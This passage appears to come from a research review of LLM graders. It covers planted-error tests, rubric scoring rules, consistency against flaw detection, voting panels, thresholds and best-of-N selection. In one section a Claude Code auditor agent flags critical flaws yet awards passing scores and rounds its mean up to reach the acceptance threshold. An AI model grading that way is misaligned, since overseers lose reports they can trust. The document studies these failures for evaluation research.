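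In another problem, the student had to determine when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by the same number. The student checked only the first three terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave the solution 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. Gemini deducted just one of the seven points for the first part, although the student hadn't proved the result for the whole sequence.

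Gemini sometimes gave credit for work that wasn't there. One student found the correct area of a triangle without showing how they worked out the sides. Gemini's feedback listed the algebra as missing, but included the explanation that the student's reference to the law of cosines "implies this step was performed". Gemini gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. This supports the idea that graders overlook gaps because they can fill them in themselves.

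We don't know in how many of the 64 cases Gemini had identified the error. The 40.6% doesn't measure this, because Gemini may have missed some of those errors, and the researchers classified the geometric-sequence case as a gap in logic even though Gemini had noticed the gap. Many of the disagreements also concern partial credit, so they show more about how graders weigh errors in general than about how they treat fatal flaws.

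### Why students' mistakes are harder to mark

All four graders did better on the LLM-written solutions in *RealMath-Eval*. Seven small models wrote these solutions by imitating students, and experts marked both sets in the same way. The two sets contained similar proportions of weak, middling and strong work, so a difference in overall quality probably doesn't explain the gap.

Students' mistakes may be harder to mark because they are less predictable. To measure predictability, the researchers split the flawed passages into steps. Before each step, they had Qwen3 8B predict the next token and recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in that step. This averaged 0.33 for LLMs' mistakes and 0.11 for students'. Two models from other developers produced a similar gap. The LLMs' mistakes also resembled one another more closely than the students' did.

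This fits the idea that graders follow model-like reasoning more easily, but doesn't prove it, since the two sets of solutions could differ in other ways. A more direct test would check whether graders make larger errors on the least predictable student solutions than on the other student solutions.

Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When 72 solutions on which Gemini had been off by at least two points were rewritten in a standard format, it was still off by that much on 64 of them. The other eight may have improved for reasons unrelated to format, because regression to the mean would shrink some of the worst errors on a second grading. Asking Gemini to verify the solution before scoring didn't help either. Its share of large errors was 34.8% with this instruction and 28.7% without it.

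LLMs often write the errors used in planted-error tests. If graders in general judge LLMs' mistakes more accurately than human ones, these tests may overstate how well graders handle human mistakes.

### Critical findings and passing scores

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a grader can give a score that doesn't match its own findings. The paper proposes replacing research papers with structured packages that AI agents can use. Each package, called a research artifact, contains the claims, the code, the evidence and a record of what the researchers tried, including what failed.

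The researchers also built an auditor, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. It reads an artifact, scores it from 1 to 5 on six criteria and lists any problems, each with a severity label. To test it, they planted the same five kinds of error in each of 23 artifacts made from machine learning papers.

| Planted error | Expected severity | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | Critical | 23 of 23 |
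| Claim recommends an approach that the record lists as failed | Critical | 23 of 23 |
| Claim goes far beyond the evidence | Major | 23 of 23 |
| Claim no longer states what would disprove it | Major | 21 of 23 |
| Experiment refers to a claim that doesn't exist | Minor | 5 of 23 |
| Total | | 95 of 115 |

The auditor caught 82.6% of the errors, and most of those it missed were of one kind. Liu and colleagues think it missed them because it worked through the claims one by one and so never reached experiments that no claim cited.

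These detection rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary flaws. Several of the errors left an obvious trace, such as a missing field or a reference to something that wasn't there. The matching rule also counted any finding about the altered claim as a detection, even if the finding was about a different problem. The test included no clean copies, so it can't show how often the auditor raises false alarms.

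But the auditor gave the wrong scores even when it found the flaw. In 22 of the 23 artifacts, it flagged the claim that recommended a failed approach and rated the flaw critical. One of its six criteria covers the record of what the researchers tried. The rubric prescribes a 1 if that record contradicts the claims and a 2 if it contains only boilerplate, yet the auditor gave all 22 artifacts a 3 or a 4 on this criterion. Differences between human and LLM standards can't explain these scores, because the auditor itself rated the flaw critical and the rubric specified the score.

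The auditor also rounded its reported mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold for 17 of the 23 artifacts. Each of these artifacts contained all five planted errors, including two that the researchers considered critical.

Even if the auditor had followed the rubric on one criterion, the artifact might still have passed. When six scores count equally, lowering one from 4 to 1 reduces the mean by only half a point. The auditor's grading rules therefore also set a minimum score for individual criteria, but this can't stop a flawed artifact if the auditor never gives a score below the minimum. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the verdict from the findings instead.

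The order of the output may be part of the problem, since reasons can affect a score only if the grader writes them first. Wahi tested this on 54 collections of code by asking for the reasons before the score, without changing the rubric. Exact matches with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. The improvement is less impressive because an earlier version of the rubric had already produced 25 exact matches. The reference scores for 39 of the collections also came from a model calibrated on human scores.

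Liu and colleagues describe their auditor as scoring the criteria before compiling its findings, and this order could have contributed to its high scores. But the order can't fully explain such errors, because the graders in *RealMath-Eval* had to reason before scoring, and Gemini still gave high scores to solutions in which it had found serious mistakes.

Telling a grader to cap the score for particular defects may not solve the problem. Wahi added such rules for memory leaks and a similar fault in user interfaces, and overall agreement with the reference scores didn't improve. But agreement was measured across all the code, most of which may not have had these defects, so the rules could still have helped with the code that did.

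### Do people agree on what is fatal?

One reply is that graders can't be blamed for misjudging a flaw if qualified people disagree about it too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a mock Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 LLMs gave the same 15 essay answers marks out of 10. They all had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

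Three of the answers reached the right conclusion but left out a legal provision that was decisive in the model answer. The provision protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. The table shows the scores from the three examiners and from the three LLMs that the researchers studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
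|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six graders recognised the omission and disagreed only about how serious it was. The official rules give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. They don't specify which category applies when a decisive provision is missing. On the first answer, examiner A considered the reasoning unusable, B and C considered it good, and the three LLMs considered it acceptable.

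Across all 15 answers, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among these three LLMs. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 and 0.79. The examiners were therefore about as consistent as the LLMs except on those three answers, where the rules left a gap.

The LLMs' scores were mostly closer to those of the more lenient examiners. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the answers a 5.5. If the strict examiner is right that the omission is nearly fatal, switching to another of these models would seldom fix the lenient grading. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three answers to one question and the examiners hadn't agreed on a standard beforehand.

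People also disagree about grades, which is a good defence of LLM graders when the rubric doesn't specify how serious a flaw is. That defence doesn't apply to the research auditor, because its rubric prescribed a low score for the flaw it had found. It is also weak for the graders in *RealMath-Eval*, because two people using the same rubric never differed by more than one point on the 50 solutions they both marked.

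Some LLMs in the bar examination study also made errors that a gap in the rules can't explain. GPT-5.4 Mini consistently wrote that the reasoning in an answer was wrong or incomplete, but still put the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. It gave the three disputed answers 7.5 or 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so a flaw it had described accurately could lower an answer's grade by four points or not affect it.

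## Does a more consistent grader miss more fatal flaws?

That depends on how the grader became more consistent (more likely to give the same work the same result each time). Averaging over many criteria makes a score more repeatable but shrinks the effect of a single fatal flaw. Raising the threshold for objecting makes verdicts on sound work more repeatable but lets more flawed work through. Grading a submission several times and combining the results can improve both consistency and detection, but it can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

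### Ten criteria and four rules for passing

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, the grader marks each one correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. One criterion is critical, for example that a treatment plan contains no lethal dose. Sound work meets all ten criteria, while flawed work fails only the critical one.

| Rule for passing | Two gradings of sound work agree | Sound work rejected | Flawed work rejected |
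|---|---|---|---|
| Meet all ten criteria | 61% | 26% | 98% |
| Meet at least nine | 93% | 3% | 23% |
| Meet at least eight | 99% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Meet the critical criterion (a gate) | 94% | 3% | 97% |

When work must meet all ten criteria, sound work passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 0.737. Two gradings of that work agree if both pass it or both fail it, which happens 0.737² + 0.263² = 61% of the time. Flawed work passes only if the grader misses the flaw and makes no other mistake, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97⁹, or about 2%.

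Requiring only eight criteria makes the verdict on sound work almost perfectly repeatable, because the grader would have to make three mistakes to fail it. But the flawed work also passes 97% of the time. The grader still marks the critical criterion as failed 97% of the time, but the rule tolerates two failures. Two gradings of the flawed work agree 95% of the time, almost always on a pass.

The more consistent of these two rules catches less flawed work, but the gate mostly avoids this tradeoff. It is about as repeatable as the nine-of-ten rule and rejects the same share of sound work, yet it rejects 97% of flawed work instead of 23%. The grader's marks are equally accurate under all four rules, so the difference comes entirely from how each rule combines them. Requiring work to meet at least eight criteria as well as pass the gate would change these figures by less than half a percentage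 point.

A gate works only if the rubric's designer knows in advance which criterion is critical. It also needs enforcing, since a grader may call a flaw critical and still award a passing score. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) therefore uses a language model to judge the criteria and a fixed program to apply the gates and combine the results.

An accuracy of 97% is optimistic for difficult material. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check single criteria against long research reports and the logs of coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria that the work met and its accuracy on criteria that the work didn't meet. The best results were 94.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the reports and 89.4% for GPT-5.4 on the logs, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%.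 If a grader were equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, and its errors were independent, requiring work to pass all ten criteria would reject 42% of sound work at 94.7% accuracy and 67% at 89.4%.

A strict rule is unstable only if the grader often fails criteria that sound work meets. Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 credited about a tenth of absent elements but almost never missed a present one. At those error rates, if the errors were independent, the all-ten rule would give 98% agreement on sound work and still reject 90% of flawed work.

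### Averaging over many criteria

The forum post *Making LLM Graders Consistent* recommends averaging scores across criteria as a general method. The LLM writes a dozen or two criteria, which stay the same for every submission. It then scores each submission from 1 to 10 on every criterion, ideally in separate calls, and the user averages the scores. According to the post, the quality of the criteria affects accuracy but has little effect on consistency, so the criteria can be somewhat arbitrary.

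Averaging does reduce random variation. If each of m scores has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the average has a standard deviation of s/√m. But a flaw that lowers one score by d points lowers the average by only d/m, so:

size of the flaw's effect relative to the noise = (d/m) ÷ (s/√m) = d ÷ (s√m)

This ratio falls as the number of criteria rises. Suppose a fatal flaw lowers one score from 9 to 1, the other scores stay at 9, and each score varies by one point from run to run.

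| Number of criteria | Average score with the flaw | Drop caused by the flaw | Random variation | Drop ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 1.8 |

With 20 criteria, the score is more than four times as steady as a single score, but the flawed submission gets 8.6 and still looks excellent. Ordinary differences in quality between submissions could easily exceed the 0.4 points it lost for the flaw.

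The flaw would lower the average more if it also lowered the scores on other criteria, either because it really affects them or through a halo effect. Grading each criterion in a separate call would probably weaken the halo effect, so it could dilute the flaw further. Arbitrary criteria are a bigger risk, because if none of them covers the flaw, the average may not fall at all. Averaging is more reasonable for poems, the post's main example, because a weak ending doesn't usually cancel a poem's other merits.

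Designers sometimes use another kind of consistency, agreement among the criteria. A grader that makes errors can look as consistent by this measure as one that makes none. Zhu tested a standard version, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, on Haiku's marks for short science answers. It came to 0.522, compared with 0.523 for marks without errors. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470, but Haiku's errors clustered within the same answers, which raised it again.

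Using such a coefficient to choose criteria could also make a grader miss more fatal flaws. If a fatal flaw is rare and unrelated to the general quality of the work, the criterion that covers it will correlate poorly with the others. A designer who removes poorly correlated criteria to raise the coefficient might remove that criterion.

### Repeated gradings when every criterion must pass

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tests the all-must-pass rule on real submissions. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A scientist connected with each original paper had proposed the follow-up's direction and set conditions for it to meet. A submission passed only if it met every criterion for integrity, completeness and scientific success. The integrity criteria covered problems such as reporting work the agent never did.

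In October 2026, the researchers reported how repeatable this grading was. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 52 submissions four times each. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

| What the four gradings agreed on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on an integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Rating on a criterion for the research direction | 89.7% | 94.9% |
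| Whether the submission passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it passes on integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it passes on all three conditions | 100% | 98.1% |

Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Astra on individual criteria but less consistent on whether a submission passed. Because a submission had to meet every criterion to pass, a changed mark affected the verdict only if the submission met all the others. The researchers suggest that Opus's changed marks more often decided the verdict, while Astra's more often fell on submissions that failed on other criteria anyway.

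In the ten-criteria example, work that fails two criteria would pass the all-ten rule less than 0.1% of the time, so two gradings would almost always agree. The rule gives inconsistent verdicts mainly on work that meets every criterion, because one mistaken mark is enough to fail it. How often two gradings agree therefore depends on the submissions as well as the grader.

Astra's perfect agreement in the last two rows is weak evidence of skill, because it never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, and a grader that rejected everything would have done equally well. Astra's rejections have some support from the scientists, who reviewed three of the AI-written papers for each original. The grading matched all 41 of their points about whether a submission had achieved its goal. But all 135 submissions in the main test failed at least one condition, so the study can't show how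 often these rules would reject sound work.

The researchers also tried a tolerant rule, under which a submission passed a condition if it met at least 90% of the criteria. This raised the number of submissions that passed on integrity from 21 to 31. The grader had marked each of the ten extra submissions as failing at least one integrity criterion. Some of those failures may be grading errors, but the rule treats a fabricated result and a grading error alike.

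For its main results, *Into the Unknown* combines repetition with the strict rule that a submission must meet every criterion. Astra grades each submission four times, and a criterion counts as met only if Astra marks it as met at least three times. In the ten-criteria example, this would raise agreement on sound work from 61% to 90%, cut wrongful rejections from 26% to 5%, and raise the detection rate from 98% to almost 100%. All three figures improve because the example's errors are independent from one grading to the next.

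### What repetition can't remove

Real errors are only partly random. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates the parts with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores by source. For a grader that uses one model and one prompt, the variation has three parts:

- Q is the variance in the scores that submissions would get if the user averaged over all acceptable models, prompts and runs.
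- S is the variance from errors that stay the same whenever this model grades with this prompt.
- R is the variance from errors that change from run to run.

If the user averages k repeats, then:

dependability = Q ÷ (Q + S + R/k)

A value of 1 means the scores contain none of these errors. More repeats shrink R/k towards zero but leave S unchanged, so dependability cannot exceed Q ÷ (Q + S).

Kishore illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 requests written in English by language learners. Three models each score every request five times with each of four prompts. In these data Q is 1.089, S is 0.417 and R is 0.108. Dependability is therefore 0.67 with one run and 0.71 with five, and it would reach only 0.72 with unlimited runs. Four gradings spread over two models and two prompts give a dependability of 0.84.

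Most of this error doesn't show up as disagreement between runs. In the simulation, five runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94) because they repeated the same systematic errors. Real graders show a similar pattern. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation of scores was two to four times as large across three LLM graders as across ten runs of one grader.

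Using several models doesn't remove the errors they share, and the formula counts those errors as part of Q. Kishore made all the simulated models reward long answers more than human raters did. This bias increased Q, which made the scores look more dependable. The combined scores also correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual standards for agreement. Only a direct comparison with answer length revealed the problem. A reliability statistic would also fail to reveal a fatal flaw that every model overlooks.

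Zhu gives an extreme case from a pilot with 20 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same scores in both runs, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000, and it would have been the same however inaccurate the scores were.

A low coefficient does not prove that the grading was poor. Zhu calculated a dependability index for pass-or-fail decisions, with the pass mark set at five of ten elements. Haiku's marks had an index of 0.60, although 93% of its decisions were correct, and error-free marks would have had an index of only 0.54. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, another statistic, was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for error-free marks. Both statistics treat the ten elements as a sample from a larger set, so they count as error the possibility that other elements would have produced a different verdict.

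Grading the same work several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce detection of flaws. If a grader detects a flaw in 70% of its gradings, a majority of nine independent gradings will detect it 90% of the time. If it detects a subtler flaw in 40% of its gradings, the majority will detect it only 27% of the time. Voting makes the grader's usual verdict more stable, whether or not that verdict is right. In the second case, the voting rule causes the loss, because on average about four of the nine gradings report the flaw but five are needed for a majority.

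In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for the same pair. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Both models are old and small. Because the target was their own usual verdict, the result measures how quickly a verdict stabilises, not whether it is correct. Majority voting can still improve accuracy when a grader is usually right. Peng and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on single criteria, though each additional vote helped less.

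### Moving the threshold

A grader can also become more consistent by objecting less readily, but it will then miss more flaws unless it also gets better at detecting them. This follows from signal-detection theory, a model from the study of perception. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models that have to decide when to act, and the theory fits graders equally well.

Suppose each grading produces some amount of evidence that the submission has a fatal flaw. For sound work, the evidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For flawed work, the curve has the same shape but a mean of 1.5. The grader objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two means is the separation, and it describes how well the grader can tell flawed work from sound work. It follows from the two error rates:

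separation = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is 1. Researchers usually call the separation "sensitivity" or d′ and the threshold the "criterion", but both words have other meanings in grading.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Two gradings of sound work agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 57% |
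| 1.0 | 69% | 16% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% | 96% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the detection rate from 69% to 84%, but also raises the false alarm rate from 16% to 31%. The separation is 1.5 in every row, so the grader hasn't become better at recognising flaws.

The last column assumes that all the variation in evidence is random from run to run. If most of a batch is sound, any overall measure of repeatability will mostly reflect agreement on sound work. A user who picks the most repeatable of these thresholds will then choose 2.0 and miss 69% of the fatal flaws. No threshold avoids this trade-off while the separation stays the same.

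More information, such as repeated gradings, can increase the separation. If the variation is purely random, averaging the evidence from four gradings halves the noise and doubles the separation from 1.5 to 3. With the threshold halfway between the means, the detection rate rises from 77% to 93%, and the false alarm rate falls from 23% to 7%. If half the variance comes from errors that recur in every grading, even unlimited repeats raise the separation only to 2.1, with a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 14%.

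### Harsher prompts

Telling a grader to be harsh is often meant to make it object more readily. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton used GPT-OSS-120B to rate explanations that four models had written in a sentiment-analysis task. One version of the prompt added three instructions to act as a "harsh but fair" critic. With these instructions, average scores fell for every model on eight of the nine criteria, and the scores spread out more. The ninth, relevance, stayed at or near the maximum of 5.

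Overton thinks the harsh version is better at separating good work from mediocre work, but the experiment had no reference scores to confirm this. Many average scores had been above 4.5 out of 5, so lowering them gave them more room to vary. The harsh grader may have found more real faults, raised more false alarms, or both.

Telling a grader to be stricter can also have little effect. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen grader checked two models' answers to factual questions. Telling it to accept an answer only if it was certain raised the share of correct answers it rejected from 8.9% to 10.4% for one model and from 11.2% to 12.6% for the other. It still accepted 68% of all the first model's answers and 76% of the second's. Moving the threshold on the grader's numerical score gave much more control.

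Other harsh instructions can stop a grader from working. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM grader on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked every script out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The prompt told the LLM to be a harsh teaching assistant, to give incomplete or faulty work the lowest defensible score, and never to give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly.

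With this prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B each gave an average score of zero. The proprietary models became harsher but did not give everything a zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 1.86 to 2.75.

Most of the increase in error came from the instructions about credit, rather than the harsh tone. On the three models the researchers examined in detail, adding both instructions about credit raised the average error to between 20 and 26 points, while calling the grader harsh changed it by less than two. The ban on partial credit works like a gate, but it conflicted with a rubric that awarded partial credit. The graders also couldn't run the code, so they had to guess whether it worked. A gate on something the grader can't check may reject sound work as well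 as flawed work.

The same prompt improved 7 of the 17 models on a machine learning exam from another course. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so grading more harshly cancelled some of their error. A harsh prompt can therefore correct a lenient grader's average without making it better at recognising flaws. However, the researchers didn't measure how often the graders caught fatal flaws.

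*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured how readily models refused requests separately from how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The prompt mostly affected how readily they refused. Harsh grading prompts may likewise affect how readily models fail submissions more than how well they spot flawed ones, but refusing a request is only loosely similar to failing a submission.

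Switching to a stricter model involves a similar trade-off. *OSReward* (2026) compared LLM graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Most were lenient and accepted many failures. Stricter ones, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model, caught more failures but rejected more successes. The best graders were about equally accurate on successes and failures, which suggests that they did better because they could tell the two apart more reliably, not because they were stricter.

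### Majority votes and single objections

A panel of graders also has a threshold, which depends on how many of them must object. Suppose three graders each have a separation of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for rejecting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Separation | Two panels agree on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader objects (no panel) | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 73% |
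| At least two of three object | 77% | 7% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Any of three objects | 97% | 40% | 2.1 | 52% |

Both panel rules separate flawed work from sound work better than one grader does, because they use three assessments instead of one. They do this almost equally well, so they differ mainly in their threshold for rejection. Majority voting gives more repeatable verdicts on sound work, while rejecting after any objection catches more flaws. If three graders each notice a subtle flaw 30% of the time, majority voting would catch it 22% of the time, and rejecting after any objection would catch it 66% of the time.

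Majority voting improves the accuracy of real panels less than it would if graders' errors were independent, because graders share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average accuracy of about 68%, and their majority vote was right 72% of the time. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

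Rao and Callison-Burch took 12 errors from each of several datasets, all made confidently by a specialised grading model, and checked whether three LLM graders repeated them. On all but one dataset, 30 to 36 of the 36 LLM verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 14 to 20 their baseline predicted. Some of these may not be real errors, because a criterion's wording can clearly support one answer while the human label gives another. But if all the graders do miss a flaw, no voting rule can catch it.

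A majority can also outvote the only grader that is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested whether panels of three graders recognised that the evidence about a claim was conflicting. When the graders had suitable labels for conflicting evidence, nearly half of the panel failures were cases where one grader recognised the conflict but the other two outvoted it. In a version with fewer labels, all three graders usually made the same mistake, so accepting a single grader's dissent would have helped less.

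*Beyond Consensus* (2025) compared a majority vote with a rule that rejected an output if at least four graders objected. The majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid outputs. The four-objection rule caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. This is a useful improvement, but the rule still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid outputs.

Rejecting a mathematical proof after one objection makes sense because a single invalid step can be fatal. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check a whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and reject the proof as soon as any check found an error. They tested GPT-5-mini on 300 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Compared with a single check, the method raised the detection rate from about 68% to 84% and the false alarm rate from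 8% to 14%. In an earlier trial on the same set, majority voting over repeated checks had almost no effect.

These rates imply only a small increase in separation, from 1.9 to 2.1, but many of the objections counted as false alarms were correct. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5-mini's and found that 10 identified critical errors the original human graders had missed, six concerned minor errors, and four were baseless. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Acting on a single objection is therefore much safer when the grader's objections are usually correct.

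### When is the trade-off forced?

A user who can only change how readily a grader objects has to choose between missed flaws and false alarms. The same trade-off applies to the number of criteria used as gates. Each added gate protects against another flaw but gives the grader another chance to reject sound work by mistake. If the grader is 97% accurate on each gate and its errors are independent, it rejects 9% of sound work with three gates, 26% with ten and 46% with twenty.

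If all ten criteria really are critical, the marks have to become more accurate to make the verdict more consistent, because removing gates isn't safe. If each mark were 99.5% accurate, ten gates would reject only 5% of sound work, and two gradings of the same sound work would agree 91% of the time.

The trade-off between consistency and catching fatal flaws isn't inevitable when the grader finds the flaw but the scoring rule discards the finding. This happens when the rule averages a failed critical criterion with higher marks or lets a majority outvote a correct objection. Users can check for this by planting flaws in submissions and inspecting the individual marks and votes as well as the final verdict. If any mark or vote reflects the flaw but the submission still passes, a different scoring rule could catch it, though the user would need to test that rule on sound work too. If no mark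 or vote reflects the flaw, changing the scoring rule won't help.

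## What follows when LLM graders select, rank or train at scale?

The harm a grading error does depends on how people use the scores. Suppose the three graders from the first example mark the work of two models. Grader A scores everything one point too low, B compresses its scores, and C scores sound work correctly but misses fatal flaws. Model X's work deserves an 8, except for the 40% that has a fatal flaw and deserves a 2. Model Y's work always deserves a 6.

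| | Correct result | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, model X | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Average score, model Y | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Model ranked first | Y | Y | X | X |
| Flawed share of X's work that passes (pass mark 5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that the best of four drafts by X is flawed | 3% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| Score difference between X's sound and flawed drafts | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

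Grader A gets only the averages wrong. Grader B deducts too little for a fatal flaw, so it ranks the wrong model first, but it still picks a sound draft whenever there is one. Grader C's scores don't distinguish X's sound drafts from its flawed ones, so using them to pick the best of four drafts is no better than picking at random.

Random errors also matter less when a grader's scores are averaged than when they are used to choose one winner. If each score is off by two points in a random direction, the average over 1,000 submissions is typically off by only 0.06 points. Choosing a winner means comparing individual scores, each still off by two points.

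### How much accepted work is flawed?

Suppose 30% of submissions are fatally flawed, and a grader rejects 70% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it accepts 90 of the 300 flawed ones and 630 of the 700 sound ones. So 90 of the 720 accepted submissions, or 12.5%, are flawed. It also rejects 70 sound submissions, a quarter of its 280 rejections.

The share of accepted work that is flawed depends heavily on what people submit. With the same grader, 3.6% of accepted work is flawed if 10% of submissions are, and 33% if 60% are. If AI tools make it easy to produce polished but unsound work, accepted work can get worse even if the grader doesn't change.

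Here, catching more flawed work reduces the flawed share of accepted work more than avoiding false alarms does. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% cuts that share from 12.5% to 4.5%, while eliminating false alarms cuts it only to 11.4%.

### Picking the best of many

Because of regression to the mean, the top-scoring submission in a large batch probably got a higher score than it deserved. Missing a fatal flaw inflates a score by a lot, six points in the example above.

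If work with missed flaws scores higher than sound work, flawed work will be more common among the top scorers than in the whole pool. This can happen when the flaw itself makes the work look better. For example, an overstated conclusion looks like a bigger discovery, and a program mistakenly tested on its own training data seems more accurate than it is.

Suppose the grader in the base-rate example gives its top score to 10% of the sound submissions it accepts and to 30% of the flawed ones. If someone picks the highest-scoring of N accepted submissions, breaking ties at random, then:

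chance that the pick is flawed = 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.875ᴺ

The chance that the top-scoring submission is flawed is 12.5% for a single submission, 18% for the best of 4, 25% for the best of 10 and 30% for the best of 50, so a longer list of candidates makes the winner less trustworthy. The effect reverses if submissions with missed flaws still tend to score lower. If only 5% of the accepted flawed submissions got the top score, the chance would fall to about 7% as the list grew. Planted-error tests usually report how many flaws graders catch but not how the missed submissions score, so it is unclear which case is more common.

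Picking the best of many can also fail because the grader can't separate good candidates from each other. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain GPT-5 achieved:

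recovery = (quality of the grader's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many users would consider acceptable. But its recovery was only 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation was misleading because some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. These differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's, but they don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

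Landesberg repeated the test with five graders on 500 of the prompts.

| Grader | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation puts these five graders in the same order as recovery does, so it has some use in choosing a grader. But it is a poor guide to how well that grader will select answers, partly because it depends on the mix of answers being graded. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart.

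Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly recovered much of what was lost when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were very easy. Comparing every pair among four answers worked less well, and in a stricter test that accounted for the cost, it did worse than scoring the answers separately.

The test didn't cover fatal flaws. The answers also came from different models or set-ups, whereas users often choose between several answers from one model. In a 24-prompt pilot using several answers from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was just 2.2%. That sample is too small for a reliable figure.

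### Training against a grader

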